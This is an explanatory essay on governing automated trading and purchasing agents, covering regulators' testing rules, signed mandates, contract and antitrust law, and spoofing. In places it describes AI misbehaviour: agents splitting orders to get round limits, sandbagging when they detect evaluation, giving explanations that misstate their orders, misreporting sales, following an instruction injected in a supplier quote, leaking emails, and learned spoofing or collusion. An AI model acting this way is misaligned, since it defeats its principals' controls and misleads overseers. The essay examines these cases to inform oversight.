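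The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that their limits were better than their tests. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they went out, but some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some of these firms lacked a good technical understanding of how the algorithms were developed. This is unsurprising because a firm can cap an algorithm's orders without knowing how it works, but needs some idea of what might go wrong to test it well.

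Firms can set limits at unreasonable levels. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, found firms with unreasonable capital and credit thresholds. A $50 million limit on an agent that normally spends $1 million would pass a check that a limit exists, but it would stop very little.

Neither set of rules applies to a shop whose agent buys kettles. The shop has to decide for itself whether to build similar controls.

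### Supervisors on models that learn

RTS 6 doesn't mention artificial intelligence. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, sets out how supervisors should apply RTS 6 to models that learn. It says that firms must retest after a material change and should consider retesting after retraining a machine-learning component.

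It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody tests. Suppose a firm retests its model only when an update changes the average order size by more than 5%, and each monthly update raises it by 2%. No single update triggers a test, yet after a year the average order is 27% larger. If the firm compared each version with the last one it had tested, rather than the previous one, it would retest in the third month.

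ESMA wants firms to apply limits to the whole parent order as well as to each child order, and to keep a running total so that a looping algorithm can't exceed the original amount, a check that Knight's router lacked.

It also distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which only warn. A trader shouldn't be able to bypass a hard block by splitting the rejected order into smaller ones. The same precaution makes sense for a learning agent. If the agent's score depends on completing purchases, and the software rejects an order for $50,000 but accepts five for $10,000 each, the agent may learn by trial and error to split its orders, even though nobody wanted it to evade the limit.

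ESMA expects trading algorithms to be explainable, which is the hardest of its expectations to meet. It derives this from the requirement that compliance staff generally understand the algorithms, and adds that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. The briefing doesn't specify how detailed the explanation has to be. A firm using a large neural network might be able to describe the model's inputs, objective and behaviour under test, but it couldn't give a reason for every order. It is unclear whether a supervisor would accept that description.

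In the United States, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) includes a new section on generative AI. According to the law firm Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA considers it essential that people monitor models' outputs and says autonomous agents may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting which systems they can reach. A firm could track and restrict an agent in these ways without being able to read its rule.

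### Signed mandates and wallets with limits

When an agent buys online for a shop, no broker checks its orders. The supplier needs to know that the agent may spend the shop's money, and the shop wants a spending limit that the agent can't change. Agent payment protocols, which are shared formats for exchanging such permissions, can meet both needs by putting part of the mandate in a form that other companies' software can check.

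A mandate for the kettle shop might permit the agent to buy up to 100 kettles from either of two suppliers, at no more than $22 each and $2,000 in total, until 31 October. The owner's device signs the mandate with a private key, a secret number that only the device holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the agent or a thief changes $2,000 to $20,000, the signature no longer matches the text and the supplier's software can refuse the order. The software can also refuse the mandate after 31 October, so a forgotten mandate doesn't stay usable for years.

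The signature alone doesn't enforce the total. The agent could show the same valid mandate to two suppliers and spend $2,000 with each, just as 500 small orders can each pass a size check. Someone has to keep a running total across suppliers. The payment company could do it, or the shop could give the agent a wallet, which is an account with spending limits set by the owner. The simplest wallet holds $2,000 and has no credit, so the agent can't spend more than that, however many suppliers accept its mandate. But if the agent has the password that raises the limit, it can get around the limit as easily as it could ignore an instruction in its prompt.

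A valid signature proves authority, in that the holder of the key approved these terms and nobody has altered them since. It doesn't prove that the owner herself used the key, that she understood what she was approving, or that an order placed under those terms shows good judgement. Suppose a cancelled promotion has left 130 kettles on the shelf and the agent orders 90 more at $22 each. The $1,980 order satisfies every term of the mandate, but the shop didn't need more kettles.

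The owner could prevent this mistake by adding a term that bars the agent from buying while stock is above 60, but the software that checks the mandate would then need a reliable stock figure. If the agent supplies that figure, the new term adds little protection.

### Testing an agent by its behaviour

To find out how the agent uses the discretion that remains, the shop can give it invented situations without letting it place real orders, and record what it does. The choice of situations matters more than their number:

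- Change an input that should matter. As stock rises from 20 to 40 to 60, the agent should order fewer kettles.
- Change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which two suppliers' quotes appear. Rewording the mandate without changing its meaning belongs here too, since small changes of wording moved the prices of language model agents.
- Go beyond past experience. Try 130 kettles in stock, a missing sales figure, or a quote in the wrong currency.
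- Put an instruction in text that someone else controls, such as a supplier's quote that tells purchasing software to order the maximum.

The shop should run each case several times, because many agents vary their answers to the same input. It should also change some inputs together, because an agent might respond sensibly to low stock and to a high price separately, but order far too much when both occur at once.

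The FCA describes trading firms that test algorithms on historical periods of market stress and quickly add new periods as they occur. Firms also send small pilot trades into the real market and examine them closely before allowing larger ones.

An agent can pass many tests and still fail occasionally. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a mistake, so even after a perfect score on 300 tests, the 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. At 500 orders a day, a 1% failure rate means an average of five bad orders daily. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones, which is doubtful for the unusual days that worry the firm most.

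Testing also relies on the agent behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, and in which they deliberately underperformed on an evaluation. A test that says "this is a simulation" or uses a supplier called Test Company Ltd may therefore be a poor predictor of real purchases. The shop can make its tests look like ordinary work and compare the results with the agent's real orders.

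### Records, explanations and updates

That comparison requires a log. For each decision, the shop should record the data the agent received, as much of the prompt as the shop can see, the model's version and settings, any searches or other actions the agent took, the order it proposed, and the result of each check. If a person changed the order, the shop should also record who changed it and why. Separate software should write the log so that the agent can't edit it.

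The log should also include rejected orders. An agent that hits its spending limit once a month may only be responding to a busy market, but one that hits it forty times in an afternoon needs attention, even though no bad order got through. ESMA expects trading firms to count how often each control blocks an order and to use those figures when they revise their limits.

The shop can also save the agent's written explanation, but this is weaker evidence than the orders because it may not describe what determined them. For example, the GPT-4 pricing agent that planned discounts of 25 to 50 cents was giving discounts of five cents. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that explanations are reliable or scalable enough to settle how far to trust an AI system.

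An agent's explanation is still useful as a prediction to test. If the agent writes that it ordered 80 kettles because stock was down to 20, the shop can rerun the case with stock at 100 and everything else the same. If the agent orders 80 again, low stock wasn't the reason. If it orders none, the explanation has passed one test, though the agent may also have responded to something it didn't mention.

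An update puts all the earlier results in doubt, because it was the old version that passed the 300 tests. When a vendor replaces the model, the shop should rerun those tests and also run the new version on the inputs from last month's log, without letting it buy anything. If the two versions order different amounts in 40 out of 500 cases, a person can review those 40. The shop should also add some new test cases, since repeatedly adjusting the prompt until the agent passes the same 300 tests will produce an agent that is good at those tests but not necessarily at other cases. The shop can only make these checks if the vendor announces updates or lets it stay on a fixed version, so it should settle that before signing the contract.

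The limits in separate software don't depend on which version is running, so they still hold on the day of an update. RTS 6 recommends cautious limits whenever a firm introduces a trading algorithm, even one that has worked well in another market. The kettle shop could do the same by putting $200 in the new version's wallet for the first week instead of $2,000.

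## Who answers for what an automated agent does

The new version of the shop's agent has only $200 in its wallet, but it can still order the wrong kettles, and the supplier will still expect payment. The agent owns nothing and can't go to prison, so a person or a company has to answer for the order. Which one often depends on what somebody knew, agreed to or intended. A judge can usually work this out if a person wrote the decision rule, but it is much harder if software learned the rule or the owner stated only a goal.

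### Contracts that no person saw

A contract made by two companies' software can bind them even if nobody at either company knew about it at the time. An English court reached that result in 2007 for insurers whose software automatically issued policies under criteria the insurers had set. Nearly every US state has a statute to the same effect. It is harder to say when a company can get out of such a contract because of a mistake.

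The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and, by its own estimate, did about 98% of the market-making there, which means placing standing orders to buy and sell so that others can trade. B2C2, another market-maker, used software that calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of that software, foresaw that there might sometimes be too few orders to calculate a price, so he gave it an artificial fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

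On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program, which could no longer read prices on other exchanges and stopped placing orders. Some customers had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the exchange calculated what they owed from the few orders that were left. The result showed that they might not be able to repay, so the exchange automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. On 19 April that price was B2C2's offer of 10 bitcoin per ether, or very slightly less. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

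Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied partly on a risk warning on its website, which said it might cancel transactions made at an "aberrant value". But its user agreement described filled orders as irreversible, and the court found no term that allowed Quoine to cancel them.

Quoine also argued that its customers had traded by mistake. Under the common law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about one of its terms and the other party knows it. A mistake about the surrounding facts is not enough. In an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The farmer could enforce the sale even if he knew of that belief, unless he also knew that the trainer thought the contract was for old oats. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside if the other party did not know of the mistake but should have, provided it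 behaved unconscionably.

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the 13 trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The majority therefore examined the state of mind of B2C2's programmer. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

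Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer can't foresee a particular future mistake. The majority answered that he need only have had that type of mistake in mind. They also extended the inquiry from the time of programming to when the contract was made. Otherwise someone could innocently write a program, discover that it was profiting from others' errors, and leave it running.

Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that B2C2 won its contract claim by four judges to one. The majority found that the customers had made no relevant mistake about a term, and that B2C2 had neither the required knowledge nor any unconscionable purpose. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of a price 250 times the market rate. The majority rejected that kind of test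 because both sides had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms.

The kettle shop could face the same question as a buyer. Suppose a supplier's software prices a kettle at $0.20 instead of $20, the shop's software orders 100, and the supplier's software accepts. If the shop's rule is "buy up to 100 kettles at any price below $22", the owner wrote it for ordinary purchases, and the supplier probably has to deliver under the majority's test. If the rule is "when a price falls below $1, order as many as they will sell", its only apparent purpose is to profit from pricing errors, and the written rule would be the supplier's best evidence of that.

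Now suppose the shop uses a learned policy. The training data contained a few misprinted prices, and the policy made so much simulated profit on them that it learned to order the maximum whenever a price drops by 95%. If the shop has frozen the policy, the policy is deterministic in the court's sense. But the court cared about determinism because the programmer had chosen what the software would do in each situation, and here no programmer chose the response to misprints. Someone picked the reward and the data that led to the order, but that person may never have thought about misprints.

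Part of the test still applies when no one wrote the decision rule, because the majority also considered what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract. If the shop's log shows three purchases at a hundredth of the usual price, and the owner reads it and leaves the agent running, a court can examine her knowledge in the ordinary way. A supplier might also argue that anyone who trains a program on price data ought to look for misprints first. Courts seem unlikely to accept that argument in every case, but it gets stronger as the problem becomes better known.

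A language model agent might write "this price is obviously an error" in its notes and then order the maximum, a problem the judges in *Quoine* didn't have to face. When a human buyer knows something relevant to a purchase, the law generally treats the employer as knowing it too. If courts treated an agent's notes the same way, the shop using the agent would be in a worse position than if it had used an unreadable policy. If they didn't, the shop could keep the benefit of a mistake that its own software had flagged. Mance's approach would avoid the problem, because he would ask whether a reasonable trader would have thought the price was a mistake and wouldn't need to establish what the buyer actually knew.

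A company usually answers for the mistakes of its own agent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite the case of Air Canada, whose customer-service software promised a price that the airline did not want to offer. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

### Price-fixing with and without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against price-fixing, applies only where competitors or their suppliers have made some kind of agreement. High prices are not illegal in themselves, and a seller may legally decide on its own to follow a competitor's prices, even if it expects the competitor to follow in turn.

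In 2015 the US Justice Department charged David Topkins, an executive at a company that sold posters on Amazon Marketplace. According to the charges, he and his competitors agreed to coordinate the prices of certain posters, and he then wrote code that made the pricing software follow the agreement. He agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. In 2016 the British competition authority fined another poster seller, Trod, £163,371 for agreeing with a competitor, GB eye, that they would not undercut each other on Amazon's British site. The two companies had set their repricing software to carry out the agreement.

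A rule such as "match this seller and never undercut them" looks the same whether its owner made a deal or came up with it alone. In the two-shop market, the faster shop's matching rule raised prices without any agreement. If the owners had discussed it beforehand, the same line of code would help prove a crime. An investigator therefore needs the messages between the owners as well as the code.

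Learned policies may leave no messages to find. The Q-learning programs described earlier reached high prices with no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate. If two shops each trained such a program independently, Section 1 would have little to apply to, even if both owners later noticed that prices had risen and were pleased. If the owners had instead agreed to use the same program because they expected it to keep prices up, Section 1 would have an agreement between people to apply to, even if neither owner could read the program.

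The gap also covers the harm that MacKay and Weinstein described, in which plain written rules raise prices without collusion. A court can't order a shop to stop responding quickly to its competitor just because customers pay more as a result. A legislature could regulate how often sellers may change prices or what competitor data their software may use, but those limits might also prevent some price cuts.

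The case of RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, falls between a deal among competitors and algorithms that learn independently. The Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential lease data and that it used the data to recommend rents to all of them. The landlords didn't need to talk to each other, because they all dealt with the same vendor.

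In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage. The settlement, which requires a judge's approval, would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' confidential data to set rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and those models could not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company would also have to change features that held back price cuts, stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

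Most of these terms restrict what goes into the software. A monitor can check the age of a set of leases without understanding how a model turns them into rents, so the terms suit a learned policy as well as a written formula. But they wouldn't stop a program from arriving at high rents using public prices alone.

Competitors do not break antitrust law merely by using the same vendor. In August 2025 a federal appeals court in California rejected a claim that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had restrained trade by each licensing the same pricing software. The customers who sued did not claim on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the court found no allegation that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to the others.

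State legislatures have started to write rules for shared pricing software. A California law, Assembly Bill 325, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that two or more people use and that uses competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

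The definition covers both written and learned rules, and it doesn't require the competitor data to be confidential. An ordinary repricer with two customers could therefore count as a common pricing algorithm. A language model that two shops use with each other's prices in the prompt might also count. The prohibitions are much narrower than the definition. The table applies the law to the two shops. Every row except the top one is an interpretation of general wording that courts may read differently.

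| What happened | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| The owners agree on prices and write rules to carry out the deal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Each owner decides alone to match the other | Legal | Legal |
| Both rent the same repricer, and each can ignore it | Legal unless they have agreed to restrain trade | Legal on the same condition |
| The vendor coerces both into using its prices | Depends on whether this amounts to an agreement that restrains trade | Illegal |
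| Each trains its own program, and both programs settle on high prices | Legal | Legal, as the shops share no algorithm |

New York's law is narrower but stricter. Since December 2025, it has covered landlords who set rents by following software that collects and processes data from two or more owners and recommends rents or similar terms. The law treats a landlord who does this knowingly or with reckless disregard as having made an illegal agreement. The state no longer has to prove an agreement, but it still has to show what the landlord knew about the software. Landlords will therefore find it harder to plead ignorance if the vendor has explained its method to them.

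### Manipulation that nobody chose

Suppose a trader wants to buy 100 shares cheaply. He offers 10,000 for sale at a price just above the market. Other traders see the offer, expect the price to fall, and lower their own prices. He buys his 100 shares and cancels the offer before anyone accepts it. This is called spoofing, and US law on futures markets defines it as making a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before it is filled.

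In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person a US jury convicted of spoofing. He had paid a programmer to write two programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. On one exchange, traders filled about 36% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Those figures suggest that the large orders were decoys, but many honest traders also cancel most of their orders. The programmer gave more direct evidence when he testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would use large orders as decoys to move the market.

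A learned execution policy could do the same thing without anyone asking for it. The reward formula described earlier does not penalize cancelled orders. If the program is allowed to place and cancel limit orders while it learns, and the market or the simulator reacts to them, it may learn to place large bids just before its own sales because they raise the price it receives. Its developers would see only the lower average shortfall they wanted.

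It is difficult to say who intended to cancel those bids. The policy cancels them reliably, so in a loose sense they were never meant to trade. But a prosecutor has to prove a person's intent, and under CFTC guidance, spoofing requires more than recklessness. If nobody at the firm knew about the pattern, it is doubtful that anyone had the necessary intent. That changes if a compliance officer reports that the agent cancels 99.9% of its large orders and the head of trading tells her to leave it alone.

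European and British law rely less on intent. Under their market abuse regulations, an order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Orders placed for legitimate reasons that fit accepted market practice are exempt, but a regulator doesn't have to show that someone meant to mislead. This standard is more workable for learned policies because the regulator can judge the orders. It may also catch a firm that took reasonable care and had bad luck, so regulators would still have to consider that care when choosing a penalty.

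US regulators can also act against poor supervision without proving that anyone meant to manipulate a market, as the SEC did with Knight Capital. A firm whose policy has learned to spoof could face a similar case if it never checked the policy's cancelled orders. The programmer's liability is less certain. US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, who had written software for Navinder Sarao, the trader whom the CFTC linked to the flash crash. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy in 2019, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and the prosecutors dropped them.

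### How far a vague instruction protects its author

An owner who tells her agent to get as much as it can from supplier rebates hasn't told it to lie. If the agent reports 500 kettle sales when the shop has made 430, she will probably still have to return the rebate, because the shop never met the condition for it and the supplier doesn't need to prove what she was thinking.

Her intention matters if the supplier accuses her of fraud. One false report that she didn't know about is weak evidence against her. But US courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so a person who believes something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it can't use ignorance as a defence. If the bookkeeper warns her that the reports look too high and she responds by switching off the log, her vague instruction is no longer much of a defence.

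A court might also ask whether the agent could have reached the goal honestly. In the die-roll study it couldn't, so "I only set a goal" would be an unconvincing defence. The shop owner's instruction is more innocent, but becomes less so on the last evening of the quarter, when the shop is 70 kettles short and has no time left to sell them.

If several layers of management contributed to the instruction, a prosecutor may not find any one person with the necessary knowledge. The supplier's claim for its money is against the company and doesn't depend on finding that person.

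### Registration, liability and identity

Trading rules assume that a regulator can identify the person or company behind a trade. Michael Selig, the chairman of the CFTC, questioned this assumption at a public forum in Washington on 28 October 2026. The forum was the first in a series, and the agency listed topics for discussion but proposed no rules, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

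The Turkish news report *Kriptoda yapay zeka işlemlerini kim denetleyecek?* describes a speech in which Selig pointed out that blockchains let AI systems hold and trade crypto assets without a bank or broker, while existing rules cover people, intermediaries and institutions that a regulator can identify. His example was a refrigerator that earns money by staking (locking up crypto assets to help run a network in return for a reward) and spends it on groceries.

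He asked three main questions:

- If software finds investments and trades for a user, does its developer have to register with the CFTC?
- Who is liable if the system gets out of control?
- Should there be a "know your agent" check, like the checks that banks make on their customers?

Selig gave no final answers, but he said that regulators should look at what the software does, who controls the trades, and the economic relationship between the parties. He added that these were his own views and not necessarily the Commission's. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he asked the industry for comments. *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon* (Corso, 2026) reports that he had said in May that the agency might introduce rules on the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated businesses.

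Selig's three criteria would probably separate written rules from open-ended agents in many cases, although he didn't put it that way. Suppose a programmer publishes a script that sells a fixed number of contracts each morning. The user picks the number, runs the script on her own computer and pays nothing. The programmer makes no trading decisions and has no continuing relationship with her. Now suppose a company runs a model on its own servers, the model decides what to trade for thousands of users, and the company takes a tenth of their profits. The company looks much more like a professional adviser or manager than the programmer does, so the argument for registration is stronger.

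A "know your agent" check would address the narrower problem of identifying whose agent is trading. An exchange could see that an agent trades for the firm with 100,000 shares, so that someone can telephone the firm when the agent misbehaves. RTS 6 already requires something similar of trading firms in the EU. But knowing whose agent it is doesn't settle whether the firm, the vendor or the company that trained the model should pay for a loss. Selig also warned that agents with similar models might all trade in the same direction at once. The market could then fall even if each agent was properly identified and within its limits.

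UK regulators have given a simpler answer in a joint statement, which is that existing duties apply. A regulated firm therefore can't excuse a breach by pointing out that an agent made the decision. Regulators can also act personally against a senior manager in a British financial firm who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. A manager who approved a written schedule can show the regulator what she read, but one who approved a learned policy can show only its tests, limits and inputs, and has to persuade the regulator that these were reasonable steps. The British position therefore settles who is responsible, but not how much a careful person must understand about the software.

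### Whether software can be an agent in law

In law, an agent is someone who acts for a principal, under the principal's control, and owes the principal certain duties. An agent's acts within its authority, including its mistakes, generally bind the principal. Scholars disagree about how much of this law can apply to software.

Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the traditional remedies for an unreliable agent, may fail when the agent is an AI. AI agents make decisions that people can't interpret, and they work at a speed and scale that no human agent can match. His opening example is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for permission, and whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt thinks these problems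 call for new technical and legal infrastructure.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, go further and argue that present AI agents can't fulfil the duties of a legal agent at all. They discuss four:

- Loyalty means serving only the principal, but the companies that train, host and adapt a model also shape what it does.
- Disclosure means telling the principal what matters, which requires a kind of insight into its own workings that the software doesn't have.
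- Care means meeting a professional standard, and no such standard exists for AI agents.
- Obedience means following lawful instructions and refusing unlawful ones, and AI agents routinely fail at both.

Their evidence on loyalty is the most relevant to purchasing. They cite a 2026 study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. They also describe an agent that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data to someone who wasn't its owner, after that person called the request urgent. A human employee might do this for a bribe, whereas the agent had nothing to gain but can't reliably tell whose instructions it should follow.

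Cheong and colleagues think enforcement is no easier. An AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it. They think the natural alternative, the rule that makes employers answer for their employees, doesn't fit a product that several companies have built and run together. It may also be impossible to show which company caused a particular failure.

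Desai and Riedl are more optimistic because they treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent through engineering, rather than trying to make software behave like an employee. Much of their case depends on APIs, the fixed sets of requests that one company's server accepts from another company's software. The kettle agent can request a quote or place an order through the supplier's API, but it can't change the supplier's prices, and the server can reject an order for a thousand kettles. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than the law's discipline of human agents. A human buyer who ignores her limit faces a penalty afterwards, whereas the server blocks the excessive order.

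This works well for authority but much less well for loyalty. Suppose the shop's mandate allows up to $22 a kettle, and the agent buys 90 sponsored kettles at $22 when an identical model costs $19. Every server accepts the order and the total of $1,980 is within the $2,000 limit, but the shop has wasted $270. Desai and Riedl say that computer science lacks an equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and they want developers to train models with that duty in mind. They also want agents to explain what they are about to do, so that users can stop a bad decision in time. They agree with much of Cheong and colleagues' account of the loyalty problem but are more confident in a technical solution.

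Much of the dispute over whether software can be a legal agent makes no difference to a supplier who wants to be paid. If it can't, the obvious alternative is to treat the software as the shop's tool, which makes the shop directly responsible for its orders. That may be stricter than agency law. A shop can sometimes disown a contract that an employee had no authority to make, but it has a weaker excuse when its own purchasing system sends the order. However, the supplier can't sue a program as it could sue a dishonest employee personally.

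The dispute matters more between the shop and its vendor. The owner pays for the 90 kettles and then has to show that the vendor broke a duty to her by favouring a sponsor. If the vendor isn't her agent, she depends on consumer law and on the contract, which the vendor probably wrote. Before signing, she could ask the vendor to promise that it takes no payment from suppliers, and to give her access to enough of the automated agent's records to check.

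### When a written rule hurts its author

A written rule can protect a principal, though not in every case. It shows what the agent had authority to do, and it can show that the principal took care. When an insider sells shares under Rule 10b5-1, the plan is part of the defence. A firm with no record of its instructions has to rely on the memory of whoever typed them.

But a written rule can prove a bad purpose equally well. Topkins's code carried out his agreement, and Coscia's instructions to his programmer helped to convict him. If the kettle shop's software contains the line "if sales are below 500, report 500", the supplier's lawyer would need little other written evidence of an intent to deceive. An owner who had asked her agent only for larger rebates would have a better chance of avoiding a finding of fraud, even if the agent sent the same report.

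A written rule can also hurt an honest principal who doesn't follow it. Knight's written $2 million limit showed that the firm had considered the risk, which made its failure to enforce the limit harder to excuse. Similarly, a test report that records a dangerous fault will count against a firm that launches the agent anyway.

This gives a dishonest principal a reason to prefer vagueness, and it might tempt an honest one to keep fewer records. That would usually do the honest one more harm than good. Where liability depends on whether a firm took reasonable care, missing records suggest that it didn't. Where intent is irrelevant, as with a broken contract or a misleading order under European rules, vagueness brings little benefit. It helps most in criminal cases, where the prosecution has to prove intent.

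The reason for a rule can matter as much as its wording. A court that had seen only Boonen's price of 10 bitcoin for one ether might have assumed that he was waiting for someone else's system to fail. But he could explain that the program needed some price to start from when there were too few orders on the exchange. A firm that writes an odd-looking rule for a good reason should record the reason that day, because an explanation written before a dispute is easier to believe than one first given at trial.
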